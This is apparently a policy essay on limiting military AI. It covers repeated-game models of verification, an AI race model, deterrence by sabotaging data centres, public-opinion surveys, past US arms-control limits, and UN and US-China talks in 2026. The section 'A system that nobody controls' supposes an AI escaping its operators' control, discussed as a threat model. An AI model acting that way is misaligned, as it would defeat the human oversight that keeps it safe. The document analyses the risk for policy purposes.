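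A government that keeps the agreement gets 4 in every round. One that cheats gets 5 for *k* rounds and 2 from then on. If each round counts *d* times as much as the one before, with *d* less than 1, the weighted average payoff from cheating is 5(1 − *d*ᵏ) + 2*d*ᵏ. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5 − 3*d*ᵏ, or *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/3.

If the other side discovers cheating after one round, *d* has to be at least 0.33, so even a fairly short-sighted government would keep its word. If discovery takes three rounds, *d* must be at least 0.69, and if it takes ten, about 0.90. Verification matters so much because finding cheating sooner makes it less profitable, even if neither government becomes more trustworthy.

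Jervis also recommends breaking a large agreement into small steps, so that neither side can gain much from a single betrayal. In this game, if smaller steps cut the reward for cheating from 5 to 4.5 and discovery still takes three rounds, the required *d* falls from 0.69 to 0.58. A limit on one kind of training run or one kind of weapon could therefore be easier to keep than a total halt. The other side must also be able to check the smaller step.

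The assumptions behind the repeated game are generous, in that inspectors always catch the cheat eventually and never accuse an honest government by mistake, and the cheated side is still strong enough to respond. If a few months of secret work on an AI system could produce a decisive lead, there might be no later rounds in which to punish anyone. Verification would have to work fastest for the systems that people fear most. Much of the work on those systems is software, which is easy to hide, though the large numbers of chips used to train frontier models are harder to hide.

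### When information makes a race more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, assumed in *Racing to the Precipice* that a race was already under way and asked how many precautions the racers would take. The paper first appeared in 2013.

Each team in their model has a capability, which depends on luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its level of safety is also the chance that the AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, or how much each team minds losing to another. At full enmity, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

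More teams and more enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, a disaster can also become more likely when the teams know more about one another's capabilities and their own.

For example, suppose two teams are at full enmity and their capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows any capabilities, not even its own, a small cut in precautions improves a team's chance of winning only a little. Both settle on a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other team could cut its own precautions and be sure of overtaking. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

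This need not conflict with the case for verification, because the two concern different kinds of information. The teams in the race model learn how capable their rivals are, and they cannot make agreements. Inspectors would find out whether a rival was keeping an agreement. In practice inspectors might learn both, since anyone who counts a country's AI chips also learns roughly what it could build. Governments would therefore have to design inspections that reveal no more than necessary.

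In the model, a leading team can maintain more safety when enmity is lower. With an advantage of 0.2, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 at full enmity, but 0.4 if enmity falls by half. The model depends on the assumption that the first team to succeed wins everything. That might be true of a race to superintelligence, but it is not true of drones or targeting software, which several countries can have at once.

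### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he points out that scholars normally use the term for rivals that build up their forces against each other unusually fast, and that military spending on AI was too small to qualify. He compares AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which armed forces adopt because they are useful for many things.

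Scharre worries that fear of falling behind could lead militaries to skip tests and field unsafe systems, and that machines could speed up combat until people lose control of it. Hegseth's January memo, which warns against moving too slowly and provides for a board to waive safeguards, looks a lot like an example of the first danger.

His argument about spending has held up less well. If Congress had approved the Pentagon's full request for autonomous systems, the American side of the competition would look much more like an arms race. But the Pentagon now seems unlikely to get most of the money, and China's published AI contracts are mostly small, so his description still fits better than the official one for now.

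If the armed forces adopt AI mainly because it saves time and lets a small team do the work of a much larger one, they will want it even if China stops and a treaty removes the fear of a rival. Scharre's argument therefore doesn't show that a halt would be easier. It gives more support to shared rules on testing, which both sides could follow without giving up AI.

### Contractors, careers and Congress

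The United States might also keep building for reasons that have little to do with China. Companies want contracts, officers want promotion in growing fields, and members of Congress want jobs in their districts. Jervis writes that cooperation is especially hard if pressure from a "military-industrial complex" makes weapons desirable in themselves.

In the Stag Hunt, a small domestic benefit from building could keep a government from reaching mutual restraint, even if it sincerely prefers that outcome. If building brings the US government an extra half point at home whatever China does, holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that China will do the same is at least 5/6, instead of 2/3. With a full extra point, the United States would have to be certain that China would hold back.

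Some evidence supports this explanation. The United States kept building missiles after it discovered that the "missile gap" was in its own favour, so fear of Soviet numbers cannot have been the whole reason. Defence suppliers were also prominent among the people who argued against a pause in 2023, which fits the explanation.

But domestic politics can also hold weapons back. Jervis expects the dilemma to weaken when money for arms competes with urgent needs at home, and the objections in Congress to the 2027 defence request were partly about money. A contractor's interest in a programme also does not prove that the threat is imaginary. A better test would be whether spending on American programmes falls if the threat clearly shrinks. If it barely falls, domestic interests are probably sustaining much of it, and a deal with China would not be enough to produce a halt.

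### A system that nobody controls

Some supporters of a pause reject the premise that building military AI gives an advantage. A weapon that fails under jamming or picks the wrong targets gives little advantage, and an AI that escapes its operators' control endangers the country that built it. Senator Blumenthal made a version of this argument when he warned about a runaway AI.

If accidents take one point off the value of building in these games, whether or not China builds too, the chance of Chinese restraint needed for the United States to hold back in the Stag Hunt drops from 2/3 to 1/3. If the expected loss from accidents is more than two points, the United States does better by holding back, whatever China does, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The race argument then fails, because a country loses nothing by stopping first.

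But this may be true of superintelligence and false of nearly everything the Pentagon now uses. Maven and GenAI.mil make mistakes, but commanders evidently think they are better off with these systems. Engineers can fix an unreliable drone, and Replicator's failures led the Pentagon to try again. Governments may also disagree about the danger. If American leaders think an advanced system is uncontrollable and Chinese leaders think they can control it, the Americans will still worry about what China might do with it, or about what it might do to everyone if the Chinese are wrong. Shared research on the risk might therefore encourage restraint more than another promise would.

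### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can restrain each other without trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

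"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. A threatened power would spy on the project, then interfere with the model's training, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or computers and, if nothing else worked, bomb the site. Since every government can expect this, none has much reason to race for dominance. The paper holds that something like this balance already exists. It recommends that governments strengthen it by making clear what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see enough to know that nobody is cheating.

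In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a credible threat of sabotage lowers the reward for building alone. If the threat cuts that reward from 5 to 3, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, and a government that is fairly confident its rival will hold back can do the same without a signed agreement.

The credibility of the threat is in serious doubt. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a rival might overlook an important advance in software or mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for supremacy. Companies can make sabotage harder by spreading training over several sites or protecting those sites better. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would be an act of war, so a government might hesitate until it was too late. It might also strike by mistake. By Jervis's standards, the arrangement also rewards whoever attacks first, because a data centre is easiest to sabotage before its model can help defend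 it.

Even if sabotage worked, it would deter only the most ambitious projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to stay competitive in military AI and to secure its supply of drones and AI chips. They propose limiting the race to superintelligence while allowing the armed forces to keep building less advanced systems.

### What the public will accept

In a democracy, voters might force a halt that officials don't want. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned a survey of 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on age, race, income, party and other characteristics. OpenDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, with nearly 40 per cent of all respondents strongly opposed, and 53 per cent supported a campaign to ban them. Those who favoured the weapons mostly wanted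 to protect American troops or feared a robot arms race, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

That fear suggests people might change their minds if they heard that a rival was building the weapons. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, who later worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, tested this in experiments he published in 2016. He asked some people a plain question about autonomous weapons and gave others extra information, for example that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them.

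Among people who saw only the plain question, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support for developing them rose significantly when others were developing them too, and support for using them rose when they would protect American forces. Horowitz said in a lecture, covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that once people heard that adversaries already had the technology, "all of a sudden those moral qualms go away".

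In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter argued that he had biased the questions by telling people about the weapons' possible benefits but never about civilian deaths or robots running out of control. She also noted that 50 per cent remained opposed after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. That is no lower than the 48 per cent who opposed them without any extra information. If the two groups are comparable, the favourable information must have swayed mainly people who had been unsure, and removed few moral qualms.

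Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that Carpenter's own survey had already shown that people opposed the weapons, so the useful test was whether anything could change their minds. He expected bad news about the weapons to increase opposition. He acknowledged using a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and that most Americans knew little about the subject. He and Carpenter agreed that the way leaders present the weapons affects people's answers, which a president who wanted a halt could presumably use too.

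In later experiments, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiments varied the information about the risk of hitting the wrong target and described the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries reacted to the risk in similar ways, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

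*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), the experiment that bears most directly on a halt, surveyed 2,500 people in the United States. Telling them that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for the weapons, as the race argument predicts. But telling them that allies were developing such weapons had the same effect, even though nobody needs a weapon to defend against an ally. Some people may simply have taken other countries' development of the weapons as a sign that they were normal or useful. Although competition from other countries increased support for the weapons, it made no difference to support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

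### Nine countries, and a class of cadets

A much larger survey gives less support to the idea that people favour military AI because they fear a rival. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, in January 2026. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated six uses of AI, ranging from studying satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

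The system that kills without human intervention received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People generally accepted the other five uses. Public opposition might therefore help to pass a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but there is little sign that the public wants to halt military AI as a whole.

The researchers then looked for attitudes that went with support for all six uses combined:

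| Attitude, per one-point increase | Change in support, in points |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 |

Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but these people were slightly more supportive of it. One explanation they offer is the security dilemma: people who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it because others will. Alternatively, people who take AI seriously may see both its benefits and its risks.

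The other results fit the security dilemma less well. People with more faith in international rules were more supportive of new weapons, although they should feel less need for them. Trust in China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. Perhaps most Americans distrust China so much that there was little variation to measure. A survey at a single point in time cannot establish causation, so the experiment by DiGiuseppe and his colleagues is better evidence for the effect of hearing about a rival's weapons.

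There is much less research on people who run weapons programmes than on the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment on a group closer to them, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The paper compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task earlier.

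The cadets were less likely to follow the algorithm when it was wrong, and their trust in it was better calibrated. This mildly supports rules that rely on human approval, though a cadet with time to think in a survey has an easier task than an officer approving strikes in a war. The cadets also volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

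The experiment measured how well future officers use AI, not whether they would give it up. The research described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* did not measure willingness to give up AI either. It tested how willing American service members were to work alongside AI systems that differed in nine ways, including their purpose and the amount of human oversight.

Carpenter's (2013) survey, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, is more direct evidence of whether soldiers want autonomous weapons at all. Military personnel, veterans and their families opposed them more strongly than the general public did, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. But the survey was done 13 years ago, before the drone war in Ukraine and before most troops could have used a chatbot at work.

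## Weapons the United States has limited, and its position on limits to military AI

At least five times since 1958, the United States has given up a weapon that its rivals could still build. It did so under presidents of both parties, and sometimes without waiting for other countries. Competition therefore does not rule out restraint. But the United States barely needed some of these weapons, so the cases are weaker evidence about AI than their number suggests.

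### Germs and nuclear tests

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were much use, because germs act slowly, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson added that the weapons are cheap, so by developing them the United States would mainly be showing poorer countries how to threaten it.

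In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. It then built a huge secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, killing more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

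The American halt therefore neither reassured the Soviet Union nor stopped its programme, and officials predict the same result with AI. Yet the United States did not restart its own programme after it learned of the Soviet one, because it did not need biological weapons to deter their use. The convention still has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections in 2001, and in September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

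The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 depended much more on what the other side did. Fallout had alarmed the public, and that summer Western and Soviet scientists meeting in Geneva agreed that a network of monitoring posts could detect most explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated a treaty. Nobody built the network, and each government simply announced that it had stopped.

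On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of nuclear tests, including the largest man-made explosion ever. It must have been preparing them during the test-ban talks. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left underground tests out of the ban because they could not agree on inspections.

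The current moratorium began when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in October 1991. A year later Congress attached a pause in US testing to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed even though he opposed the pause. China stopped testing in 1996. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and could check its ageing warheads with simulations and laboratory experiments, so it gave up less than a newer nuclear power would have. A worldwide network of sensors now makes all but very small explosions hard to hide. The Senate rejected a permanent test ban treaty in 1999, and the treaty has never taken effect.

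In October 2025 Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, although the organisation that runs the monitoring sensors said it had detected nothing that matched a weapons test. Trump's order put the testing moratorium in doubt but did not end it. The dispute with China shows that even a well-monitored limit can weaken when it covers explosions too small for the sensors to detect.

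### Warheads, lasers and satellites

Bush made the fastest of these cuts himself. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised fears that the Soviet government would lose control of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. On 27 September he announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He challenged Gorbachev to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

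A treaty would have taken years, and the Soviet Union had only three months left. Acting without one was faster, but it meant that neither side could inspect the other. American officials later complained that Russia had not destroyed everything it had promised to, and outside estimates say Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads today. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin said he had moved some to Belarus. The United States is now developing a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, which would bring back a kind of weapon that Bush removed.

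The blinding-laser ban came before the weapons had spread. By 1995 the US Army was close to buying a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes and optical sensors, and a Chinese company was offering a similar weapon for export. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons. That September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and in October it cancelled the rifle laser. Governments adopted the ban the same month, as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Armies had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and American troops would also have been targets of blinding lasers.

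The protocol forbids using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It doesn't forbid developing them, and it provides for no inspections. Lasers that measure distance or dazzle someone temporarily are still permitted. China joined in 1998, and the United States ratified the protocol in 2009. No army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular part of its arsenal. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite this precedent, partly because they have been negotiating under the same convention.

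In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would no longer test missiles by destroying satellites. Five months earlier a Russian test had left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. The United States depends on satellites more than any other country, so it had the most to lose from debris. More than 30 countries have made the same promise, but Russia and China have not. The pledge covers only destructive tests, which radar can detect, and lets the United States keep missiles that could hit a satellite.

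### What made restraint affordable

The first column of ratings is a rough judgement of what each limit cost the United States when it accepted it.

| Limit | Military value given up | Could outsiders check it? | Did rivals follow? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low | Hardly | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and cheated | Since 1969 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | High | Large explosions only | Yes, until 1961 | Almost three years |
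| Nuclear tests, 1992 | Medium | Yes, except very small ones | Mostly; small tests are disputed | Since 1992, in doubt since October 2025 |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | Low on land, higher at sea | Hardly | Partly | Since 1991, now eroding |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Use perhaps, designs no | Yes | Since 1995 |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests | Low | Yes | Russia and China did not | Made in 2022 with no end date |

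Verification mattered less in these cases than one might expect. The United States gave up biological weapons, tactical nuclear warheads and blinding lasers with almost no means of checking whether other countries did the same. It could do this because, even if a rival cheated, it was better off without the weapons or could replace them. A government in that position does not face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nuclear testing, which the United States suspended in 1958, was more valuable to it, and that moratorium collapsed as soon as the Soviet Union resumed testing.

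The United States has also given up weapons it valued. In a 1987 treaty, it and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. With these intrusive inspections, both governments accepted a limit that neither would have kept alone. It lasted for three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

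### The weapons missing from the table

This sample is biased because it contains only weapons that the United States agreed to limit. For each of these, there are many others, such as submarines and stealth aircraft, that no government seriously offered to give up. Governments also find it easiest to give up the weapons they want least. A fair test would count every proposed limit, including those that failed. Nobody has a complete list, because some proposals were discussed only in secret.

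The failure around 1970 to ban missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, resembles the problem with AI. Satellites could count missiles but not the warheads inside them, so the best time for a verifiable ban was before either side finished its flight tests. The United States finished first and began deploying the missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union had its own within a few years. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. An upgrade to a drone's software is even harder to see from outside than the number of warheads on a missile.

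American policy on anti-personnel landmines shows how easily a limit can be reversed when it depends on a president's decision. President Clinton called for the mines' eventual elimination in 1994 but refused to join the 1997 treaty that banned them, mainly because the military wanted them for the defence of South Korea. President Obama gave them up everywhere except Korea in 2014. Trump lifted that limit in 2020. Biden restored it in 2022 but had agreed by the end of 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth scrapped Biden's policy in a December 2025 memo.

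American practice changed much less than American policy. US forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, even in years when policy allowed it. The mines' reputation and the risk to advancing American troops apparently limited their use more than official policy did. But even a strong taboo can weaken when a threat comes closer. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty.

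### Conditions for limiting military AI

Paul Scharre, who disputes the idea of an AI arms race, examined a much longer list of arms control successes and failures with Megan Lamberth in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that narrower limits may work. In their account, governments decide whether they want a limit by weighing the weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. The limit must also be workable, which depends on how clear the line is between what is allowed and forbidden, whether compliance can be checked, and how many countries must agree.

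These conditions fit the historical cases fairly well. Blinding lasers were horrible, not very useful and easy to define, and the ban on them has held. Landmines are horrible but useful, and the United States has repeatedly changed its policy on them. The Biological Weapons Convention set a clear prohibition but included no means of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union violated it.

Applied to AI, the same conditions favour some limits much more than others:

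- A rule that AI must never decide to launch nuclear weapons costs little, has a clear line and needs only nine countries. Checking it would be very difficult, but no government seems eager to break it.
- A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would appeal to a public that dislikes them. But jamming makes autonomy more valuable, dozens of countries can build drones, and governments disagree about how much human judgement is enough.
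- A pause in training frontier models would give up a great deal. On the other hand, it would depend mainly on two countries, and inspectors could count the chips in large data centres.
- A total halt does badly on every condition, because it would cover maintenance software and chatbots as well as weapons.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest ways to check limits on military AI even though outsiders cannot see its software. Governments could accept intrusive inspections, limit computing hardware, or write rules about things outsiders can observe, such as a system's physical features or behaviour. For example, a ban on arming a certain kind of uncrewed boat would be easier to check than a ban on letting its software choose targets. But it would also cover many boats that a person controls, so armed forces would resist it more.

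Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, draws three lessons from nuclear weapons in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). Two of them are that shared norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised groups of experts can start governments negotiating. The 1958 meeting in Geneva is an example of the latter, because scientists first had to persuade their governments that nuclear tests could be detected. A similar group is beginning to form in AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to back international efforts to slow automated AI development. The letter did not specify how, so nobody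 has yet persuaded governments that breaches of an AI limit could be detected, as the Geneva scientists did for nuclear tests.

Maas's other, less encouraging lesson is that complicated systems whose parts react quickly to one another have accidents that no single safeguard prevents. He expects much military AI to behave this way. So far, the United States and China have mainly been willing to offer each other promises of human control. Such promises could fail even if both sides kept them, because the person in charge might not understand what the system was doing in time to stop it.

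### Declarations the United States signed, and one it did not

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. In Qi's summary, it calls on governments to follow international law and take steps to reduce bias, accidents and unintended escalation. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration has no legal force and bans nothing. An early version included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the final text that November left it out.

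Biden repeated that promise with Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, when both leaders affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify compliance. Still, it was the first time China had made this commitment jointly with the United States, and Qi calls the statement an important political foundation for further cooperation.

The United States has since become less willing to sign even general statements. It endorsed the non-binding documents from the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" over such limits.

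### Votes in New York, talks in Geneva

The change is easiest to see at the United Nations, where the General Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The vote totals for 2023 come from the United Nations, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2026 totals come from *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, a report in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior.

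| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The resolutions also became more demanding. In 2023 the committee asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in October 2026 it called for negotiations on rules. An American government could reasonably have supported the first text and opposed the last, but the administration has also opposed milder texts. In November 2025 the United States was one of five countries to vote against a general resolution on AI in the military, which passed with 166 votes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Only Russia and North Korea opposed the first version of that resolution in 2024.

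It also opposed a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. Britain and France also voted against it, although both had already promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the United States wants to give up human control, and better evidence that nuclear powers don't want the General Assembly telling them how to run their command systems.

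China's position is less clear, since it abstained from votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China's ambiguity is calculated, because it says it supports a binding agreement "when conditions have matured". An American official could cite that phrase as proof that China will never sign, but it could equally mean that China is waiting for the United States.

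The most important talks of 2026 took place in Geneva among the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Netherlands oversaw the negotiations, and in September the members agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The members then had to decide at their November review conference what to do with the text.

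Before the conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating rules, and campaigners and the Red Cross wanted to finish within a year. Excélsior reports that the United States instead proposed a five-year process leading to a document with no legal force. The Red Cross wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict all others.

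*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that on 21 November the members agreed on a two-year mandate for government experts to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complaining that governments had merely agreed to talk for a 14th year.

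The convention works by consensus, so the United States could have blocked the mandate but did not. It accepted a shorter timetable than it had proposed and kept open the possibility of a non-binding document. Campaigners mainly blame Russia for the weak result, although Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) also lists the United States and Israel among the opponents of regulation.

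The same consensus rule applies to any final text, so one objection could block it in 2028. Supporters could then negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines. They have the votes for it, but a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out several of the armed forces developing these weapons.

### The dialogue with China

Talks with Beijing matter more for a pause, because the United States and China have most of the leading AI laboratories. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank hopes Chinese cooperation could change his answer but admits it might not.

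China had hinted at its own conditions a little earlier. In a post, its state broadcaster asked for "genuine security threats" to be separated from ordinary technological competition, and for any rules to apply equally to American companies. It also raised the idea of joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could do serious harm. Many in Washington read the post as a signal from the government, though its conditions are vague enough to justify either a deal or a refusal.

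The two governments announced their dialogue at the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are almost identical. They provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a channel for reporting incidents. The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the September talks, including an agreed definition of a security threat serious enough to justify slowing down, and a working group on how to do so. The official texts clearly include only one of the five, the emergency channel.

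Even the channel needs work before it can be useful. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Qi wants the channel used only to find out whether an apparent AI failure is real, whether it is spreading and whether someone has faked it. A message might give the time, the sector affected and the steps taken so far, and leave blame for later. This could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not slow either country's programme.

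On 10 November Bessent described a broader agenda, in which he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be a small step towards verification, because inspectors could check a limit on dangerous models only if the two countries agreed on how to recognise such models. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

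After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent described their understanding on human involvement in military decisions but left its scope unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first says that humans should be involved in "any" military decision. He then says that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person.

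These versions would have very different effects. If a person must be involved in every decision, a drone could not choose a new target after losing its link to the operator. If a person only has to approve each major operation, a general could launch a thousand drones and let them pick their own targets. Maven already satisfies the looser version, as does almost everything else the Pentagon uses.

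China's public account is narrower. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The report does not mention a military agreement. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Trump said both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though he had spent the autumn attacking domestic limits on AI. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

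### Which limits have a precedent

Conditions on use are the most plausible of the five outcomes, because both governments already say they accept one. The agreement on nuclear weapons is close to a rule that each would follow anyway. A stricter condition, such as human approval of each target, would require them to give up more, and nothing in the American record since 2025 suggests that the administration would agree to it.

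A ban on one class of military AI is plausible if the class is narrow and the weapons are not very useful. AI control of nuclear launch is the best candidate. Autonomous drones seem closer to landmines than to blinding lasers, because commanders want them and neighbours of a hostile power may want them even more. The United States could still forbid a few kinds of autonomous drone, perhaps those whose behaviour its own officers cannot predict.

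A total halt to military AI development would have no precedent. Nixon came closest when he gave up biological weapons, but this ended only one class of weapon, and defensive research continued. The country could also replace those weapons, whereas it has no comparable substitute for AI.

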